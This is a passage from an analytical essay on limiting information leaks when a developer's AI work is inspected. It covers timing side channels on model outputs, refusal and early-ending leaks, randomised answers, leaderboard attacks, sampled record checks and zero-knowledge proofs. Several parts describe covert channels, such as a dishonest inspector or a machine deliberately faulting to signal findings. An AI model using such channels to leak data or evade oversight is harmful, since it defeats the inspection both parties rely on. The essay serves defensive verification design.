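Language models are especially exposed to this because they write one token at a time, so longer outputs take longer. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) recovered the number of output tokens from response times, even over the network from a popular commercial model. In classification tasks, the number of tokens revealed the class with over 70% precision. The Auditor's verdict is a single word, but its model writes a lot of reasoning first.

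Rowstron expects varying network delays to hide most of the timing differences when the Auditor uses a remote model. The results of Zhang and colleagues make this doubtful, particularly for differences as large as 16 versus 126 seconds.

An eavesdropper may be able to learn about a model's answers without receiving them. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how to infer the topic of an encrypted chat from the sizes and timing of the data packets. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker who shares a server with the victim's model and times their own memory reads to estimate the length of the model's output and, if its refusals are short, whether it refused a request. If an inspection runs on a shared server, another customer might therefore learn something about it.

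Taking a fixed 20 minutes per answer, as Rowstron suggests, would close this leak, but 40 answers would then take more than 13 hours, whereas his audits took between 20 and 85 minutes in total. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) shows that a system can keep its timing leak below any chosen limit by delaying its outputs, though this makes the system slower. For example, if the Auditor released every answer after either five or 20 minutes, each question would have eight possible outcomes, and a session could leak at most 120 bits.

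### Refusals and early endings

Rowstron mentions an optional extension in which A approves each question before the Auditor answers it. A refusal then becomes a fifth possible answer, which raises the limit from 80 bits to about 93. The increase is small, but a refusal can still reveal the answer, as in the company archive case.

An example from database research shows a leak that is harder to foresee. Suppose three employees' bonuses add up to $15,000, and B has already learned this total from the database. B then asks for the largest bonus. The database refuses any question whose answer would reveal a particular person's bonus. If the largest were $7,000, the database would answer, since B wouldn't know who got it. It refuses only if the largest is $5,000, because all three bonuses must then be the same. B can therefore work out every bonus from the refusal.

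To prevent this, the database would have to refuse the question whatever the bonuses were, because one of the possible answers would be revealing. *Query Auditing*, a UT Austin slide deck, calls this simulatable auditing, because B could work out for itself which questions the database will refuse.

A session that ends early can also reveal information by where it stops, even if every answer was the same. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* gives the example of a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and freezes when it reaches a secret number, so the last number printed is the secret. An inspection could leak in the same way if something in A's files made the Auditor crash, or made A end the session, at a particular question. B might receive only "true" answers and still learn which of 41 possible points the session reached, which gives up to 5.4 bits.

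Askarov, Hunt and their co-authors prove that an attacker who relies on this kind of leak can do no better than a brute-force search, so the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the secret. A single session of 480 questions would reveal only 8.9 bits through the point at which it ends, while 480 free yes-or-no questions could reveal 480 bits. Mestel proves that for every system in a broad class, the leak grows either with the logarithm of the length of the interaction, which he calls "safe", or in proportion to that length, which he calls "dangerous".

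Allowing a session to end early also adds only 0.4 bits to its 80-bit limit, because counting all the shorter transcripts raises the number of possible transcripts by about a third.

### A few decisive bits

The counting limit caps the factor by which B's chance of guessing a secret can rise, so the protection it gives depends on what B knew beforehand. If B's best guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, a factor of 2^80 rules nothing out, and ten good yes-or-no questions are enough to find the answer. The limit guarantees some protection only for secrets that B had less than a 2^−80 chance of guessing, such as keys and weights. It often guarantees none for a training method, because B has read A's papers, tested its chatbot and perhaps hired some of its former staff.

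A secret with more than 80 bits of uncertainty may still be unsafe if B can check its guesses elsewhere. For example, suppose the secret is a password with 100 bits of uncertainty, and B has already stolen the file it opens. After B learns 80 bits, about a million possibilities remain, and a computer could try them all.

A single verdict can be enough when side information has left only two possibilities. Suppose B's researchers have concluded that A's latest model gets its abilities from one of two new training techniques, and testing either would take B six months and most of its computers. With one verdict on whether A used the first technique, they would know which to try. That verdict carries one bit, the same as a verdict on whether A's code has more than some number of files. A can't tell which verdict is more useful to B by counting bits, and it may not know which techniques B is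 considering.

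## Which defences against label-only attacks carry over to inspections?

Limits on questions protect a developer under inspection much better than they protect the owner of a public classifier, because the counterparty asks few questions, under its own name, and by rules that both sides have accepted. Random noise carries over badly. Strong L2 regularisation and differentially private training, the two training methods that protected classifiers best, don't help, because they only reduce what a model remembers about its records, and an inspector can read the records directly.

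### Coarser answers and one shared budget

Hiding a classifier's scores failed as a defence because attackers could make up for the missing scores by collecting more labels, which were easy to get. B is limited to 40 questions, so any detail that the inspector leaves out of an answer is much harder to recover. If the inspector reported a test result as a score from 0 to 1,000, each answer could carry about ten bits. If the inspector reported only whether the result met a pass mark that both sides had fixed beforehand, each answer would carry at most one bit.

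Removing "unsure" and "error" from Rowstron's four possible answers would cut the limit for a session from 80 bits to 40, but it would weaken the inspection a little, because an inspector who can't answer "unsure" has to guess. Counting every doubtful case as a "fail" would avoid the guessing but produce more appeals, which also leak information.

Query limits also work better in an inspection. A public service usually sets its limit per account, and a determined attacker opens more accounts, as Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories did. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, to keep published scores equally accurate, the organiser of a machine-learning competition needs a hidden test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. B can't open a second account with the inspector, because A signs a ticket for each session. B's allies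 could still make queries of their own, but A can prevent this from adding to the total by insisting on one limit for all the counterparties together. A tight limit hinders B little if B only wants to check an agreed standard. It hinders B more in an open-ended investigation, as Rowstron's longer audits showed.

### Verdicts with a coin flip

Survey researchers have used random noise to protect people's answers since the 1960s. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they belong to the Communist Party and gives each of them these instructions.

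1. Flip a coin and keep the result secret.
2. If it lands tails, answer truthfully.
3. If it lands heads, flip again, and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

This method, randomised response, produces a correct answer 75% of the time. Anyone who answered "yes" can say the coin decided it, but the researcher can still estimate how common membership is. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) explains that if a share *Y* of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 2(*Y* − 0.25). With 400 "yes" answers out of 1,000, the estimate is 30%, give or take about three points.

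Randomised response is the simplest example of differential privacy. A party member answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-member with probability 1/4, so the truth changes the probability of either answer by a factor of 3. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, use this argument to prove that ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

If the inspector flips its verdicts in the same way, so that a quarter of them are wrong, each verdict carries at most 1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.19 bits. One verdict can multiply B's odds by at most 3, whatever B believed beforehand. If B thought A was equally likely to have used either of two training techniques, a verdict that would otherwise have settled the question would leave B 75% sure.

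Counting bits can't give A this kind of protection. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that even a very short answer may not be differentially private, because differential privacy rules out revealing even a few bits about one person.

The error rate is too high for an inspection. A survey can tolerate wrong answers because they average out over 1,000 people, but an inspection is about one developer. The last column of this table assumes that 5% of the developers an inspector examines are breaking the rule.

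| Verdicts flipped | ε | Most bits per verdict | Wrong verdicts expected in 40 | Share of "fail" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.71 | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.53 | 4 | 32% |
| 25% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 10 | 14% |

Even if the inspector randomly flips only one verdict in 20, half of its accusations are false, and A can answer any accusation by saying the verdict was flipped. Checking the files again on appeal would correct the false verdicts, but it would also remove the protection. Noise would suit a regulator who wants to know what share of 1,000 companies store passwords unencrypted, without learning which ones.

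### Storing the noisy answer

B could remove most of the noise by asking the same question repeatedly. If the inspector flips a new coin each time, the majority of nine answers is right 95% of the time. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if someone gives 75 "yes" answers out of 100, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about one in 10^24. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) gives the general rule that the ε values of successive answers add up, even if each question depends on the previous answers. Nine answers at ln 3 each give an ε of almost 10, which is hardly any protection.

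RAPPOR, a system Google has used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, avoids this by flipping the main coin only once. The browser stores the noisy answer and bases all its later reports on it. If the stored answer has an ε of ln 3, the guarantee stays at ln 3 however many reports the browser sends. Each report also gets fresh noise, so that nobody can use the stored answer to recognise a particular user.

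An inspector could also store its randomised answers and reuse them when a question is repeated. But the operators wipe the inspector after each session, so A would have to keep the stored answers in a form it can't read or change. Related questions are a more serious problem. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that storing an answer protects less when the true value changes predictably, and give the extreme example of asking people their age in days every day. B could ask whether A's training run used more than 10^27 operations, then more than 1.01 × 10^27, then more than 1.02 × 10^27. The inspector would flip a new coin for each question because the wording differs, but the true answer would almost certainly be the same. The inspector would have to recognise when two questions are nearly the same, and B would have a strong incentive to disguise the similarity.

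### How competition scores leak the hidden labels

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem with repeated answers. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, a team typically gets test inputs without their labels, submits its predictions, and sees a score on a public leaderboard. It can then improve its predictions and resubmit, and over many rounds it learns something about the hidden labels from the scores.

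Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a two-class competition that ignores the test inputs altogether.

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each input, choose the label that most of the kept lists give it.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The attacker uses only one bit from each score, whether it was above 50%. By a rough calculation, with 4,000 hidden labels, 1,000 submissions would produce a final list scoring about 61%, and 40 would produce one scoring about 52%. On new inputs, the attacker would still do no better than guessing. Restricting answers to one bit therefore doesn't prevent this attack, but allowing only a few submissions makes it nearly useless.

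Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Most random lists score within a point or two of 50%, so after the first few submissions the attacker almost always sees the same number and can't tell which lists to keep.

With the Ladder, for *k* submissions and *n* hidden labels, the error in the leaderboard's best score grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. With Kaggle's ordinary rounded scores, the attack can increase the error in proportion to the square root of *k*/*n*, which grows far faster with the number of submissions. The Ladder also did little harm to an honest competition. When Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the rankings for 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings changed very little, and the changes were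 not statistically significant.

An inspection could use the Ladder to protect either side's secrets. Suppose B's test questions are secret and A may submit a revised model after each failure. If A saw an exact score each time, it could gradually fit the model to the test. With the Ladder, A would learn only about large improvements.

To protect A, the inspector could test the model every month and give B a new score only when it is at least five points above the highest reported so far. On a scale of 0 to 100, B would receive at most 21 different scores, however long the inspections lasted. But B would miss smaller changes. If A's last reported score were 48 and the agreed limit 50, a rise of three points would break the agreement without triggering a new score, so B would still need a separate verdict on whether the score is over the limit.

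### A budget for failures

Dwork and colleagues studied the same problem in ordinary data analysis. Analysts often set aside part of their data, the holdout set, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. The first check is reliable, but if they use the result to adjust the analysis and check again, they begin to fit the holdout set as well.

One experiment used data with 10,000 attributes and labels chosen at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most related to the labels, using the holdout set to confirm each one. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

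The remedy, Thresholdout, compares each result on the analyst's own data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets back the figure they already had. If they aren't, the analyst gets a noisy version of the holdout figure. The software stops answering after a fixed number of such disagreements. In the experiment, this prevented the false result. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of disagreements stays well below the square of that size.

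SparseValidate, a simpler version, gives yes-or-no answers and limits the total number of questions and the number of failures separately. Its proof relies on counting possible transcripts, as the 80-bit limit on Rowstron's sessions does. Suppose A and B agree that the session ends at the first "fail". A session of up to 40 questions then has 41 possible transcripts, which carry at most 5.4 bits. If the session ends at the third "fail", the answers to even 1,000 questions carry at most about 27 bits, less than the 40 bits that 40 unrestricted yes-or-no answers can carry.

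A budget for failures therefore lets B ask far more routine questions for the same leakage, which makes it one of the few defences that can strengthen an inspection. If a developer breaks many rules, however, B would learn about only the first few breaches. That seems acceptable, because a confirmed breach would presumably lead to talks between the governments anyway.

The failure budget protects short secrets much less. Suppose B knows that A's training run used between 10^26 and 10^28 operations, and the session ends at the first "no". B could ask whether the run exceeded 1.12 × 10^26, then 1.26 × 10^26, and so on up to 10^28 in 40 steps of about 12% each. The first "no" would reveal the figure to within about 12%. Without a failure budget, B could have found six such figures at least as precisely with the same 40 questions, so the budget keeps B from learning five of them.

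### Questions fixed in advance

Agreeing on all the questions beforehand rules out B's searches, but it also stops B from following up on surprising answers. How much B loses depends on how often it gets surprising answers.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a thought experiment in which a scientist tests one hypothesis after another on a holdout set, hears only "true" or "false", and stops after a few are confirmed. Before testing anything, the scientist could list the hypotheses they would try if every one failed. That list would contain everything they would actually test up to the first success. So choosing hypotheses along the way gives them no advantage until a "true" arrives.

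The same holds for B with "pass" in place of "false". As long as A passes everything, B could have written all its questions in advance. Nakkiran and Błasiok object that such a list is impractical in science, where one good hypothesis may take months, but writing 40 compliance questions is much easier. B could also keep the right to a second session after a "fail", so it could still investigate when it has a reason to.

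The more serious weakness is that A can prepare for questions it has seen. An agreement can reduce this problem by fixing the kind of check in advance and requiring that the records to be checked be chosen at random.

### Random samples from committed records

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk. It describes a system built around random checks, meant for rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. The system separates the devices that collect evidence from the computers that examine it.

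1. Simple devices on the network cables of A's data centre compute hashes, or short fingerprints, of all the traffic that passes. B receives only the hashes, and A keeps the traffic.
2. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random. A must put the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside its own facility. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, A fails the check.
3. At least three separate machines, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, rerun the recorded work and check it against the rules.
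4. If the machines agree, the result leaves in a format that both sides settled beforehand. A's equipment retransmits it in batches or at random times, so that the timing carries no message, and B's machine checks that A hasn't altered it.

If nothing is wrong, B may receive no more than the hashes it asked about, which it already had.

Random sampling means B needs few checks. If a share *p* of the records break the rules, *n* random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 300 checks that find no breach, B can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the records break the rules, and after 3,000, fewer than about 0.1%. These figures don't depend on how many records A has. Random sampling also stops B from steering the checks towards the records it finds most interesting.

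In Rowstron's system, the inspector can't notice a file that A left out at the start. The devices on the cables in Cankaya's design fix this weakness because A doesn't choose what goes into the record. A might still try to bypass the cables, for example by sending data by radio.

Sampling makes the inspection less likely to catch rare breaches. If one record in a million is forbidden, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding one. For a rule such as "no document from this list", an inspector should search all the data. Sampling suits rules about repeated activity, such as how A uses its chips from day to day.

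Cankaya also identifies a leak that the release step can't remove. B's machine could deliberately give a wrong result, so that the three machines disagree and no result is released. B would learn one bit from the missing result, which could signal something its machine had found in the data. The draft therefore also sets a budget for faults, and exceeding it would trigger an investigation. The draft leaves open how much leakage the two sides should accept from faults and retries.

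Two features of the design could let B target its questions again. A may label the hashes, for example as "prompt completion" or "file download", so that B can request the kind of record it wants. B can also recheck old records with new software, which makes cheating riskier for A but increases the number of verdicts over the years. Each feature would need its own limits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

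A could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince B that a statement about A's secret files is true without letting anyone read them. The statement must be one that an exact calculation can check, for example that the operations in A's training logs add up to less than 10^26. A's computers produce the proof, and B checks it on its own machine. B learns nothing about the logs beyond what the statement implies.

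This removes the inspector, so a dishonest one can no longer use false alarms to pass on what it has read. But the verdict is no less informative. If B can choose the statements, it can search for A's compute figure as it could with an inspector, because B concludes that a statement is false whenever A can't supply a proof. Forty statements can still reveal 40 bits, so the limits on questions and failures remain necessary.

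The proof can also require A to publish part of the secret. Cankaya notes that standard systems for proving what a neural network computed hide its weights but require its architecture, including the number of layers, to be public. Frontier companies often keep their architectures confidential. One newer method hides the architecture of convolutional networks and reveals only their approximate size.

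Proofs take a lot of computation, but random sampling makes them usable. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for every request. Cankaya estimates that a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to prove a random sample, and that a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of its requests broke the rules.

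Many inspection questions depend on human judgement or a laboratory test rather than an exact calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, by Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, proves that zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general for such questions, even if the checker has plenty of time. The argument applies, for example, to a company that claims to have a molecule that passes every test but wants to hide its structure.

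A table could have a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The company claims that some row contains only passes, but keeps secret which one. A cheat who has no such molecule could pick a row at random and behave exactly as an honest company would if that row were all passes. The checker can expose the cheat only by looking up at least one entry in that row of the real table. A reliable checker must therefore usually look up the row that the company has in mind. But it would do the same with an honest company, and so learn which molecule the company is hiding.

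The proof assumes that test results are as unpredictable as random bits. It shows that some checks can't be zero-knowledge, but it doesn't show this for every inspection question. It also extends to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

The same paper describes a way around this result. If whoever supplies the outside judgement cryptographically signs each answer, the company can prove to the checker that it holds signed answers supporting its claim, without revealing them. In A's inspection, an expert could read the model's responses to questions about biological weapons and sign a judgement on each one. A could then prove to B that the model had stayed below the agreed limit without showing B the responses or the individual judgements. A would still have to trust the expert with the responses, and B would have to trust the signatures.
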